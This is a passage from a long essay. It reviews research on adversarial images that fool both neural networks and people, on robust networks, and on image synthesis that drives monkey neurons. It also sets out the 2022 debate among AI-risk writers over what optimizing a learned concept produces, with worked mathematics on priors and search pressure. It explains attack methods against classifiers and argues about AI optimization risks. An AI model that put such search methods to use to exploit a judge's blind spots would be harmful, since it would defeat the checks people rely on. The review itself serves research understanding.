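Both kinds of network influenced people, although self-attention has little in common with the anatomy of the visual system. Veerabadran and colleagues think the shared sensitivity comes mainly from subtle regularities in how groups of pixels vary together in photographs, rather than from a likeness between networks and brains. Networks pick up these regularities from training on photographs, and people from a lifetime of looking at the world. This is plausible, but the experiments don't identify the regularities.

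If people and networks respond to the same regularities, something else must explain why networks respond so much more strongly. Veerabadran and colleagues list several possible reasons: people learn from richer experience than a set of photographs, use their eyes for many tasks besides naming objects, understand scenes in three dimensions and have feedback connections. Networks with some of these advantages resist attacks better. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers a geometrical explanation, which is that the images a network assigns to a category can vary in far more independent ways than the images a person would assign to it. This gives an attacker many more ways to alter an image so that the network misclassifies it.

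### The dispute over fooling images

The altered photographs still show recognizable animals and objects. Researchers have also debated whether people respond as machines do to "fooling" images, which are patterns rather than photographs. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment, people usually preferred the machine's label to a random one, but colour alone might explain this preference.

Zhou and Firestone anticipated this objection and replaced the random label with the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for a golden blob it had classified as a bagel. Of the people tested, 91% still agreed with the network more often than chance. In another experiment, they used eight images that looked like coloured television static, and 81% of people matched them to the network's labels better than chance. They concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines will classify such images.

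Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and objected to how agreement was counted. When people chose from all 48 labels, about 90% of them matched the machine more often than chance. But guessing produces one match in 48 on average, so a person needed only two matches to count as agreeing with the machine. By this measure, about 45% of people guessing blindfolded would also count as agreeing. The average person matched the machine on about 5 of the 48 images, and none of the 335 people matched it on half.

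Some of those matches were also unsurprising. One image that the network labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments, offering people four labels for each of ten of the images. With random alternatives, people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. When the alternatives named objects that shared the image's visible features, they chose it 28.5% of the time. For example, the network classified an image containing a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano, and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

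Agreement between people and the network also depended on the choice of image. Each category had five fooling images, and in a preliminary study people picked the ones that looked most and least like the category. Agreement was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. When Dujmović and colleagues generated new static images, agreement fell to chance overall and did not exceed it for any single image. Using images that fooled many networks at once did not help either. With competing labels to choose from, two networks agreed about such an image more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time.

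The images may still resemble the network's labels despite the 28.5% result, because Dujmović and colleagues chose the competing labels by eye to be difficult. An orange curve looks a bit like a volcano, but also a bit like a lighter. People can use the colour and the curve to rule out "penguin", whereas the network assigns "volcano" over 99% confidence with 1,000 labels available. Zhou and Firestone also doubted that people truly recognized most of the images. The two groups therefore agree that people notice some of the features the network uses, and the new experiments show that these features usually aren't nearly enough for people to arrive at the network's label.

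The dispute only partly addresses whether human concepts have degenerate maxima. The search that produced the fooling images maximized a network's score, not a person's. People don't see a volcano in the resulting image, which shows that it isn't the image they would rate most volcano-like, but the one they would rate highest still might not show a real volcano.

### Looking for longer

Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. The same distinction applies to the altered photographs, because people in the experiments with pairs judged only resemblance. Someone who says that one omelette looks slightly more like a cat still sees an omelette. People made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues had them classify single pictures altered by up to 16 levels.

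Extra viewing time also helps people identify images with the larger changes. In an example from Elsayed and colleagues, four of the six people who briefly glimpsed an altered picture of a spider called it a snake, but none of the 13 who saw it for longer did. This is a single picture chosen as an illustration, but the slides also report that the effect on people "mostly vanishes" with long viewing. The team also altered a picture of a cat so that it looks like a dog however long one looks at it, but they had picked a cat that already looked rather like a dog, and they didn't use the picture in the experiment.

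*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports instead that pictures altered by common attacks do fool people. But if people call an altered cat a dog after a proper look, the attack may have changed what the picture shows. The paper notes that the original labels no longer match what people see in these pictures, so those labels are a poor standard for counting mistakes.

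A bias could matter even if nobody misidentifies anything. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the person seem more or less trustworthy. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both studies, worries that similar targeted control could make people outraged or sell them a brand of soda. The experiments support the claim about targeting, since people's choices followed the category the researchers had aimed at. But they give no evidence about trust or spending, and a shift of 2 to 7 points between near-identical pictures is far too small to count as control.

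It is still unclear why people are less affected when they have more time to look. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback in the brain may make human vision more robust. Another possibility is that people remain highly vulnerable even with unlimited time, but to changes that a search on one-way networks doesn't find. These experiments can't distinguish the two explanations, because every altered picture was made using an artificial network whose errors only partly overlap with ours. The small biases are therefore a minimum estimate of how much a slight change can influence a human viewer. Researchers with better models of human vision have since found changes that overturn what people see at normal viewing times.

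## Stronger image changes found with robust networks and brain recordings

These larger effects came from robust networks, image classifiers that researchers have trained on adversarial examples so that small changes no longer alter their answers. This adversarial training works like ordinary training, except that a search comes before each adjustment of the weights:

1. A short gradient search looks for the change to the photograph, within a fixed budget, that makes the network's answer as wrong as possible.
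2. The training program adjusts the weights so that the altered picture gets the original label.
3. The program moves on to the next photograph. The weights are now different, so earlier changes may no longer work and the search has to find new ones.

In symbols, training looks for the weights w that minimize the average, over all photographs x with labels y, of

max loss(w, x + δ, y), taken over every change δ no larger than ε

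where the loss measures how wrong the answer is and ε is the budget.

Adversarial training makes a network much less sensitive to faint patterns that mean nothing to a person. Changing a robust network's answer usually requires a more drastic edit to the image, such as redrawing an outline, and a person might respond to that too.

### Nine animals in a fifth of a second

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this on people. They used networks to search for two kinds of change to photographs of dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. One kind only had to make the network misclassify the photograph, while the other had to make it give a particular wrong label, such as "crab" for a dog.

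The experiments limited the total distance between each original picture and its altered version. Each picture consists of 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, so no two pictures can be more than 388 apart. Two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. The main experiments allowed changes of up to 30, or about 8% of the range for a typical colour value. Random changes of that size don't affect what people report.

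People recruited online saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no mask before or after it, and then chose one of nine animals with no time limit. When a robust network guided a change of size 30, people chose an animal other than the original about 90% of the time. When the change was aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Changes of the same size guided by an ordinary network had almost no effect.

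These effects are far larger than the biases of a few percentage points that ordinary networks produce in human viewers. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, but nobody in the experiment could study a picture for as long as they liked.

People were also not much harder to mislead than the networks. For a fair comparison, Gaziv and colleagues tested the pictures on a second robust network that hadn't been used to make them. The changes had to be about twice as large for people to make errors at the same rate as this network.

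The experiment had no "none of these" button, so people who couldn't identify an image still had to choose an animal. This may explain part of the 90%, but not the 60%, since guesses would have been spread over all nine animals. As with the fooling images, a forced choice also doesn't show that the viewer accepts the label. When the search started from random noise, people chose the target animal 70% of the time, but the pictures of some animals often looked unconvincing.

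A change of 30 is also large enough to draw an object into the picture. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, cite earlier work by Tramèr and others showing that a change above 20 is enough to fool people by pasting in a small object. As a control, Gaziv and colleagues blended each photograph with one of the target animal, up to the same limit, and people chose the target no more often than before. But blending spreads the change across the picture, while pasting concentrates it in one place, so this control doesn't rule out that the network had in effect painted in a small crab. If it had, people who answered "crab" may not have made an error.

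Stanislav Fort gives an informal example with a stricter limit on each pixel. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), he describes attacking a classifier that combines predictions from many layers of a network at several resolutions, without changing any pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255. He showed two of the resulting pictures to a lecture audience with a short list of possible labels, and most people mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain. Two hand-picked pictures can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that Gaziv's result doesn't depend on one particular type of robust network.

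### Faces altered to mislead monkeys and people

Brain recordings can also guide the search for image changes. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) recorded from 22 neurons in parts of a macaque monkey's brain that respond mainly to faces. They fitted an artificial network to predict these neurons' responses to about 1,000 pictures. Then they searched for changes to photographs of human faces that the network predicted would make the neurons respond as they do to monkey faces.

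Human viewers had at least a second to look at each picture and several seconds to answer. At the largest change, they called 64% of the altered human faces monkeys. Control changes such as blurring fooled them at most 14% of the time. The same kind of picture had less effect on the monkeys. Yuan and colleagues trained a program to tell human from monkey faces from the recorded neurons' activity alone, and it classified about 19% of the altered human faces as monkeys. But the program used only a small sample of neurons, and the pictures that fooled people most also tended to shift the neurons' activity most.

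For comparison, they ran the search on 14 ordinary networks at once, much as Elsayed and colleagues had done with ten. The resulting pictures barely affected the neurons or the unhurried viewers, even though the changes were easy to see.

However, blending in a real human face worked better than using models of the brain at making a monkey's face look human or making people see a face in random noise. At the largest change, blending fooled people 77% of the time with monkey faces and 94% with noise. The 94% is less surprising than it sounds, because the instructions told people to look for faces, and a human face blended into noise is arguably still a picture of a face.

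Yuan and colleagues estimate that fooling people took image changes over 100 times larger than fooling ordinary networks did. This ratio uses squared differences between pixels, which exaggerates the gap. The networks classified half of the human faces as monkeys at a mean squared difference of 2.1, and people did so at 750. A typical pixel therefore changed by 1.4 brightness levels for networks and 27 for people, a factor of about 19. Even that is probably too high, because researchers can search a network directly for changes that fool it but have only an approximate model of the brain.

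### Driving single neurons past their natural range

Other experiments used a neuron's responses to guide the search. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) recorded from six monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognizes objects. The search used a generative prior, a learned model of realistic images that keeps the search close to them. This prior was a network that had learned from over a million photographs to turn a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture.

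Each experiment began with 40 random textures. The monkey looked at them while an electrode recorded how strongly the neuron fired. A program kept the ten lists of numbers that had generated the pictures that made the neuron fire most, and produced 30 new lists by mixing and mutating the lists. It then showed the monkey the next 40 pictures and repeated the process for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours.

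In 25 of the 46 experiments, the neuron's strongest response to an evolved picture differed reliably from its strongest response to a natural one. The response to the evolved picture was stronger in 24 of those 25. The picture evolved for one neuron showed a brown shape topped by a smaller pink and brown patch with dark spots. When the researchers later showed that neuron 2,550 natural pictures, it responded most to monkeys' faces and torsos.

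The evolved pictures were not lifelike, and some showed no identifiable object. Ponce and colleagues suggest that a neuron may respond to how far something lies along a dimension that helps tell objects apart, and that the most effective pictures lie further along it than anything the animal would normally see. This resembles the open-ended responses that Ghirlanda and Enquist found in whole animals.

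These results come closer to a maximum test than most experiments with gull chicks, because each search tried thousands of pictures. But the few thousand natural pictures tested, or about a hundred in some experiments, are a small part of what a monkey might see, so a better one may exist. Ponce and colleagues checked this more thoroughly in an artificial network, where most evolved pictures activated the chosen unit more than any of 1.4 million photographs did. It is also unknown whether any evolved picture was the best possible. Repeated searches with the same neuron ended in pictures that shared some features and differed in others, and many different pictures may activate a neuron equally strongly.

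The same thing happens at an earlier stage of vision. In *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2018) used a network to synthesize images that pushed neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area, beyond their highest natural firing rates. According to Yuan and colleagues, the synthetic images in the later full study activated the chosen neurons more strongly than hundreds of naturalistic images did.

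### A nearly invisible change can be enough

While Ponce's search could change a picture completely, Guo and colleagues asked how little they had to change an ordinary photograph to alter a neuron's response. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, where each electrode typically picked up several neighbouring neurons. They used a robust network to predict which changes would have the most effect, tested these on the monkey, retrained the network on the results and tried again. Over six days, the effect of the smallest changes grew considerably.

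At each site, they found which categories of photograph drew the strongest and weakest average responses, then altered pictures from the weakest category. On average, a change of 4.0 raised the response to the level for the strongest category. A change of 10 raised it to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for unaltered pictures from the strongest category. The altered pictures usually didn't look like that category. For example, an altered picture of a dog could still look like a dog but produce a stronger response than any of the objects in the site's strongest category.

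Guo, Gaziv and their colleagues measured changes on the same scale, and the results of Yuan and Elsayed can be converted to it.

| Total change | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 | People detect it 51% of the time, against 50% for guessing |
| 1.7 | One pixel turns from black to white |
| 4 | A site's response to its weakest category rises to the level for its strongest |
| 9 | People choose the target animal 10% of the time, with the best robust network |
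| 30 | People choose the target animal 60% of the time |
| 42 | People call half of the altered human faces monkeys |
| 49 | The most that Elsayed and colleagues' limit allowed in their main experiment |
| 130 | Typical distance between two photographs |

The comparison is rough because the tasks and pictures differed, but it suggests that single sites respond strongly to changes several times smaller than those that alter what people report.

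Units in an ordinary network were about ten times as sensitive to image changes as the monkey's neurons, but units in the robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. Guo and colleagues had assumed that robust networks were still more fragile than brains. The neurons' true sensitivity must be at least as high as measured, because a better model of the monkey's brain could only find more effective changes.

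This puzzled them, because monkeys and people seem to recognize objects reliably using neurons that are easily disturbed. They suggested that recognition may be less reliable than it seems, or that the brain may correct the errors of single neurons by combining signals from many neurons. Gaziv's later experiment with people supports the first explanation, since a search with a robust network can find image changes that overturn people's answers. But changing people's answers took much larger image changes than disturbing single neurons did, so the second explanation remains possible.

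### Why a neuron's maximum is not a concept

Most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to things that have little in common. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a single neuron that responds to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. The picture that excites such a neuron most may contain a shape that all three share, rather than a good example of a centipede. So we can't assume that a neuron that responds most to dogs is the brain's dog detector, or that the picture that excites it most is the brain's idea of the perfect dog.

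A judgement about what a picture shows also draws on a huge number of neurons. Suppose, as a simplification, that the brain decided whether something was a dog by averaging the activity of 1,000 neurons. Pushing one of them up by three standard deviations, a very strong response, would move the average by only 0.003. A search that pushed all 1,000 neurons up by 0.3 each would move the average by 0.3 and affect the judgement far more, even though no single neuron would respond unusually.

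In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), researchers deliberately made the first kind of change, aiming to raise the activity of chosen sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex without changing the others. On the first day, they recorded the responses of about ten sites to at least 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted a robust network to these responses and used it to alter a new set of photographs, which they showed to the monkey the next day.

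In one experiment, they targeted three sites in turn, using 50 photographs:

| Site | Response to unaltered photographs (spikes per second) | Average response when targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 to 294 | 514 |
| 2 | 78 to 223 | 252 |
| 3 | 27 to 164 | 152 |

At the first two sites, the average altered photograph had more effect than the best unaltered one. Activity at the other sites barely changed. Across the later experiments, with three monkeys and more complicated targets, the intended effect was about 2.6 times as large as the side effects. The network had predicted better results.

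Gaziv and colleagues describe the changes to the photographs as nearly imperceptible, and suggest that many different states of this brain area may correspond to the same visual experience. If so, a search can drive a neuron far beyond its natural range while the viewer still sees the same dog. This is plausible, but they didn't test what anyone perceived. They also recorded from about ten sites in an area with some 10 million neurons, so they can't tell how much the changes affected the rest of it.

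Neurons do affect what we see. When Yuan and colleagues designed pictures to produce a pattern of responses across several face neurons, the pictures also misled people. But a picture that maximizes one neuron's firing is a degenerate maximum only for a detector that consists of that neuron alone, and no one identifies dogs with a single neuron. To test a person's concept, we need to know what the person says about the picture.

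### Networks that predict equally well

If a robust network guides searches better than an ordinary one, it might be because it models the visual system better. Tests with natural photographs hardly show this advantage. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted an ordinary network and a robust version of it to the responses of face neurons in two monkeys. Both predicted the neurons' responses to new photographs about equally well.

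Prince and colleagues then used each network to alter ten photographs in small steps meant to gradually raise or lower a neuron's firing. In the first monkey, the correlation between intended and actual responses was 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the ordinary one, and in the second it was 0.71 and 0.31. The robust network seemed to alter the outlines of faces, while the ordinary one relied more on textures such as hair and fur.

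They also made pictures that one network predicted would excite a neuron and the other predicted would suppress it. Only the robust network's predictions were positively correlated with the neurons' responses. In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers evaluated this more systematically and again concluded that predicting neurons well doesn't guarantee being able to control them.

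Something similar seems to be true of hearing. In *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) built artificial sounds for which an ordinary and a robust network predicted different brain responses. Brain scans showed that the robust network's predictions were substantially more accurate in every region of the human auditory cortex they tested, a difference that had not been visible with natural sounds.

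These studies show why an ordinary network is a poor guide to what could mislead a person. Two models can classify all natural images the same way and still classify the unusual images that a search produces differently. But outperforming an ordinary network is easy, and it doesn't show that a robust network categorizes unusual images as people do.

### Robust networks that disagree with people

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this by setting robust networks against each other. They used four networks trained to withstand changes of up to 4 levels out of 255 per pixel. The best network correctly classified 79.7% of unaltered photographs and 62.3% under a strong attack within that limit.

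For each picture, they assigned two of the networks different categories out of eight, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. Then they searched for a picture that would get a high score from each network for its own category, by maximizing

P(lion, according to network 1) × P(race car, according to network 2)

The product is close to 1 only if both networks are confident and they disagree. Earlier researchers had searched for such pictures by altering pixels directly, but when both networks were robust, the results were often unrecognizable. Reznik and colleagues therefore used an image generator as a prior. The search adjusted 130 numbers that controlled the generator, including two that set the mix of the two categories. All the pictures contained something that looked like an object, though some were hard to name.

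They made 1,008 pictures and showed them to 60 people, ten of whom judged each one. Viewers had no time limit to choose between the two categories and say whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

On pictures aimed at a given network, people agreed with that network 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. People mostly agreed with each other, so ambiguous pictures don't explain this result. The majority choice of the other nine viewers predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten viewers agreed, the networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

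The four networks' average agreement with people had to be about 50%, because each picture divided two networks and every answer agreed with exactly one of them. One network could still have matched people much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated viewers who shared a particular network's preferences, and found that this network would have scored 85% to 88%. With real viewers, none of the four networks stood out in this way. The experiment therefore shows that none of them was close to human judgement on these pictures, but the 50% average doesn't measure how far away they were.

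Reznik and colleagues got a better measure by testing 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. On average, these networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people who saw the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time. Both figures would presumably be higher for ordinary photographs, since the search had selected pictures on which robust networks disagree. But people judged the same pictures and still agreed with each other more often than the networks agreed with them.

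Among the 17 networks, there was no reliable relation between how well a network withstood attacks and how often its judgements agreed with people's. A network can therefore be robust without having categories like ours.

This happens because adversarial training requires a network to give the same answer to a photograph and to very similar images, but doesn't teach it where "lion" ends and "race car" begins among images that differ more from the photograph. Birds that learn to reject cuckoo eggs have the same limitation.

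This result is compatible with Gaziv's, in which people chose the robust network's target 60% of the time. To turn a dog into a crab for a robust network, a search can add features that people also associate with crabs. This requires the network and the person to share some features, but they can still draw the line between the two animals in different places. The networks also differed in their training. Gaziv and colleagues trained theirs with a limit on total distance, and found that networks trained with a limit on each pixel, like those in Reznik's study, were significantly worse at steering people towards a target. The classifications of networks trained with a total-distance limit might match people's more often on pictures like Reznik's, but nobody has tested this.

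The comparison may also make people look better than they are. Each of Reznik's four networks did worst on pictures aimed at it, and agreed with people 65% to 72% of the time on pictures aimed at the other three. The search never targeted a particular person, because nobody has a good enough model of an individual's vision. Reznik and colleagues note that each person may have their own weaknesses, which will remain hidden as long as researchers can only search using a substitute for that person's vision.

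## What appears when an artificial network's concept is maximized

Researchers have to search a person's concepts through a substitute, but anyone who has an artificial network's weights can run a gradient search on the network itself. This search doesn't always find the true maximum, because it may settle on a picture that scores higher than similar pictures but not higher than all others. It still comes much closer to the maximum test than experiments with gulls or people can.

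In 2022 several people who write about the risks of AI argued over what such a search would find if it looked for a human face.

### The argument over the most face-like image

One reason to expect powerful AI to go badly is that human values may be fragile, meaning that a machine that learned all but one of them might still create a terrible world. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on image classifiers and AI risk, gives the example of an AI that values experience but has no equivalent of boredom, and so might fill the universe with copies of the one experience it rates highest.

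*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares values with faces. A face without a nose doesn't look like a face, so we could call faces fragile, as values are said to be. Yet networks that generate faces include a nose, although nobody gave them a list of parts. Language models likewise put English adjectives in the conventional order, size before age before colour, without anyone programming the rule. If networks can learn such complicated patterns from examples, perhaps they can learn human values too.

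Nate Soares replied that he would be reassured when the image a network scores as most face-like looked human. He accepted that an AI can work out what a face is, but argued that asking it for the most face-like thing possible would produce something that isn't much like a human face.

Jacob Cannell thought this misdescribed how image generators work. A diffusion model, the most common kind, learns to turn random noise into a realistic picture by removing the noise a little at a time. A second network, which has learned to match pictures with descriptions, steers the process towards what the user asked for. Together they produce a realistic picture that fits the description, and more computing power makes it more realistic, not more extreme. Cannell agreed that following only the second network would produce garbage, but he considered that a misuse of the system.

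He expected a strong generator with a weak judge to fail differently. Someone who asked for a happy human might get a photorealistic picture of a corpse, which would be a serious error but not grotesque in the way Soares had in mind.

Ege Erdil answered that people avoid maximizing the judge's score because they know it fails, and that this failure was the point of the example. A network can perform very well on typical inputs and still be unsafe to connect to a powerful search. Erdil guessed that one or two in every million generated faces would look very unrealistic. Such errors hardly matter for pictures, because a bad face does no harm and developers can correct the network afterwards, but they matter a great deal when a single error can be catastrophic. Erdil was less worried about AI than Grace was, but he thought realistic faces were poor evidence for her conclusion.

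Other people in the discussion tried to settle what "most face-like" means. One of them took a face generator, set all its random inputs to zero, their most probable value, and got an ordinary face. That is the generator's most probable face, but Soares was asking about the highest-scoring one. Another compared the problem to writing an excellent essay, where the most probable essay is no use and the writer needs a reliable way of judging quality.

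Someone also wondered whether an image that drove a particular person's face-detecting circuits as hard as possible might be just as unsettling as the network's images. Cartoon faces may already be a step in that direction. The pictures that Ponce and colleagues evolved for single monkey neurons are consistent with this idea, though the picture that a neuron responds to most strongly isn't the same as a person's idea of a face.

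Cannell and Soares therefore more or less agreed about what an unrestrained search would produce, but disagreed about whether future AI systems would run one. Cannell expected these systems to plan the way image generators draw, by proposing realistic plans and steering them towards good ones.

### The mathematics of maximizing and sampling

Let x be a picture and c the category "face". A classifier estimates p(c|x), the probability that a given picture shows a face. Soares's search looks for the x that makes

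log p(c|x)

as large as possible. How often pictures like x occur in the world doesn't enter into it.

A generator of the kind Cannell described also uses p(x), the probability of coming across the picture x at all. This is the generative prior. The generator draws pictures at random with probabilities proportional to

p(x) · p(c|x)^g

where g is the weight given to the score. With g = 0, it produces ordinary pictures of anything. With g = 1, the formula is Bayes' theorem, and if both estimates are right, the generator produces faces just as they occur in the world. Taking logarithms and dividing by g gives

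log p(c|x) + (1/g) · log p(x)

which shows that the second term fades as g grows. At very large g, the generator is back to Soares's search.

A single feature is enough to see how fast this happens. Let x be the size of a person's eyes, measured in standard deviations from the average, so that p(x) is a standard bell curve, proportional to exp(−x²/2). Suppose that the logarithm of the score rises in step with x, because bigger eyes always look more face-like to this judge. Then the generator's probabilities are proportional to

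exp(−x²/2 + gx) = exp(−(x − g)²/2) · exp(g²/2)

The last factor is the same for every x, so the result is a bell curve with the original width, centred on g. If eyes average 30 mm across with a standard deviation of 2 mm, a weight of 1 gives eyes of about 32 mm, which plenty of people have. A weight of 10 gives eyes of about 50 mm, so large that two would barely fit on a head.

A probability can't keep rising like this, because it can't exceed 1. The last column of the table uses a score that levels off, p(c|x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

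| Weight g | Most common x if the score keeps rising | Share of natural cases at least that large | Most common x if the score levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | About 1 in 10²³ | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | Effectively none | 3.4 |

So a generative prior restrains the search only while the score's weight is modest, and how much weight is too much depends on the shape of the score. A score that stops rising once the eyes are clearly recognizable does little harm even at a weight of 10. But many searches increase a network's raw score, which has no upper limit. This is the number the network calculates before converting its answer to a percentage. Responses in animals differ in the same way, with some peaked and others open-ended.

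The scores in the example vary smoothly, but real scores can have isolated pockets of error. Suppose that a certain kind of static is a trillion times rarer than good pictures of faces, and that the judge gives the static 99.9% and the faces 90%. The static's advantage is a factor of only 1.11, so the weight has to reach about 265 before the generator produces static as often as faces. If the search uses raw scores instead, and the static scores 10 units higher, a weight of 2.8 is enough. Below that point the output looks fine, and a little above it nearly everything is static, so someone who turned up the weight gradually might get no warning.

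Training a generator to maximize a learned score involves the same trade-off. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the original generator. If the score is x, as in the example, and the penalty has weight β, the ideal result is again a bell curve centred on g, with g = 1/β. The drift, measured by the standard Kullback–Leibler divergence, is g²/2. Raising g from 1 to 10 therefore raises the average score from 1 to 10 but the drift from 0.5 to 50, so each further gain in score sacrifices more realism than the last.

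How far a search strays depends on its method as well as its computing power. Picking the best of many ordinary samples doesn't get nearly as far as a gradient search. The largest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 2.5, and the largest of a million about 4.9. Reaching 10 this way would take around 10²³ draws, whereas a gradient search can move there step by step.

One of Erdil's allies in the discussion concluded from this that using a prior sacrifices quality for realism. The loss is small for faces, because good pictures of faces are typical ones, but it could be large when the best answer is unlike anything people have done before. As a test, this commenter predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would struggle to produce a normal-looking face, however hard the judge steered it. Cannell replied that a planner could learn from its own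 simulated plans, so that new things gradually became typical. Both are reasonable guesses, but neither commenter offered experimental evidence.

### How a detector can be right about every sample and still fail

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that demonstrates Erdil's claim that good performance on ordinary cases doesn't guarantee good performance under search. A network had to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After training on a million points, it made no errors on ten million new ones. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid (a stretched and squashed sphere), which along most of its axes lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one instead of between them. The network therefore misclassified some points on the spheres, but none of these appeared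 among the ten million random draws.

A made-up example with 500 dimensions shows how this is possible. Suppose the learned boundary is 0.9 from the centre along half the axes and 1.6 along the other half. To classify a point, the network divides each coordinate by the boundary's distance from the centre along that axis, squares the results and adds them up. It labels the point "inner" if the total is below 1.

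A random point on the inner sphere has a little of its distance along every axis, so its total is close to 0.81, the average of 1/0.9² and 1/1.6². A random point on the outer sphere has a total of about 1.37. The network labels both correctly, and because random points vary from these totals by only a few hundredths, it almost never makes an error. But a search can find an inner point whose whole distance lies along one short axis. That point has a total of 1.23, and the network labels it "outer".

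Random points average over the network's errors, while a search adds them up in one direction. A picture has far more dimensions than the spheres, and a face generator's output is also a random sample. A million good faces are therefore strong evidence that the next face will be good, but weak evidence about the highest-scoring one. Erdil was right about this, although the spheres are too artificial to show how bad the highest-scoring face would be.

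The unrecognizable fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2014 showed how bad the results of maximizing a concept could be in the networks of that time, as Soares's reply would predict. But those networks had not been trained on altered pictures.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a network entirely on adversarial examples. For instance, a picture of a bird altered so that another network classified it as a bicycle was labelled a bicycle in the training set. The new network still did well on ordinary photographs, so the faint patterns added to the pictures must carry real information about what a photograph shows, even though people don't notice them. On this account, the network's error is to treat a pattern that accompanies bicycles in photographs as sufficient for a bicycle. An unrestrained search can then produce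 the pattern without the bicycle, much as Magnus's cylinder produced the flashing without the butterfly.

### Whether a better detector has a better maximum

Cannell's remedy was to keep the search close to realistic pictures. Another remedy is to improve the detector until its highest-scoring picture is acceptable. The evidence on whether this works comes from robust networks and is mixed.

Aleksander Madry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on handwritten digits. When they searched for changes that would fool it, small changes rarely worked, and the larger ones that did made sense to people. The search turned a 9 into a 7 or a 4 by removing part of the loop, and an 8 into a 3 by removing the middle of the left side. A search against an ordinary network would have scattered faint specks across the picture. Some meaningless specks still appeared with the adversarially trained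 network, and the researchers warned that other kinds of attack might still succeed.

Digits are easy, but Gaziv and colleagues got a similar result with animals when they searched from random noise. People usually picked the robust network's target animal, even though no generator kept the pictures realistic. So whether Soares's prediction holds depends on the detector. A change in training can change the result from static to a picture with recognizable animal parts, though it hasn't yet produced one that people would accept as the best possible example of a dog.

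People had already disagreed about how far this improvement could go. In 2018 Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would always have what he called weird squiggles, inputs on which they fail, and that more computing power wouldn't remove them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought that a network with enough capacity and data could probably learn to classify all the altered pictures correctly, and that this would take a larger network than classifying most of them. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* treats Gaziv's result as a clue that Christiano may be right, because the changes that fool a robust network also change what people see.

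Reznik's experiment makes this less encouraging, because people sided with the robust networks no more often than chance. The experiment came close to the failure that Cannell described. An image generator kept the pictures from turning into static, but the search found pictures that looked like objects and that the network labelled wrongly by human standards.

A generator doesn't guarantee even this much realism. Ponce and colleagues also searched through a generator, and many of their pictures weren't lifelike, because a search can give a generator inputs unlike any that produce normal pictures. To act as the prior in the formula, the generator must be paired with a penalty for unusual inputs.

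A reader of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raised a further difficulty with adversarial training. With photographs, limiting perturbations to small changes keeps the old labels correct. When a whole situation is being judged, and a powerful AI may change any part of it, there is no obvious limit to set and no old label to rely on. Developers could ask people to label each new situation, but that is slow, and people may misjudge situations that a search has picked out.

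### Static that language models prefer to good news

All these detectors sort pictures into categories. Language models are a better test of rich concepts because they can answer questions about what things are made of, where they come from and why people want them. In *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, searched for the inputs that these models most prefer.

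To do this they needed a score. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes how they built one from choices. They inserted two conversations into a model's context, presented as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it more happy or less sad. They repeated this with many pairs of conversations, images and audio clips, using 56 models in all. Then they gave each option an average value μ and a spread σ that best accounted for the choices. The standard formula for such a model is

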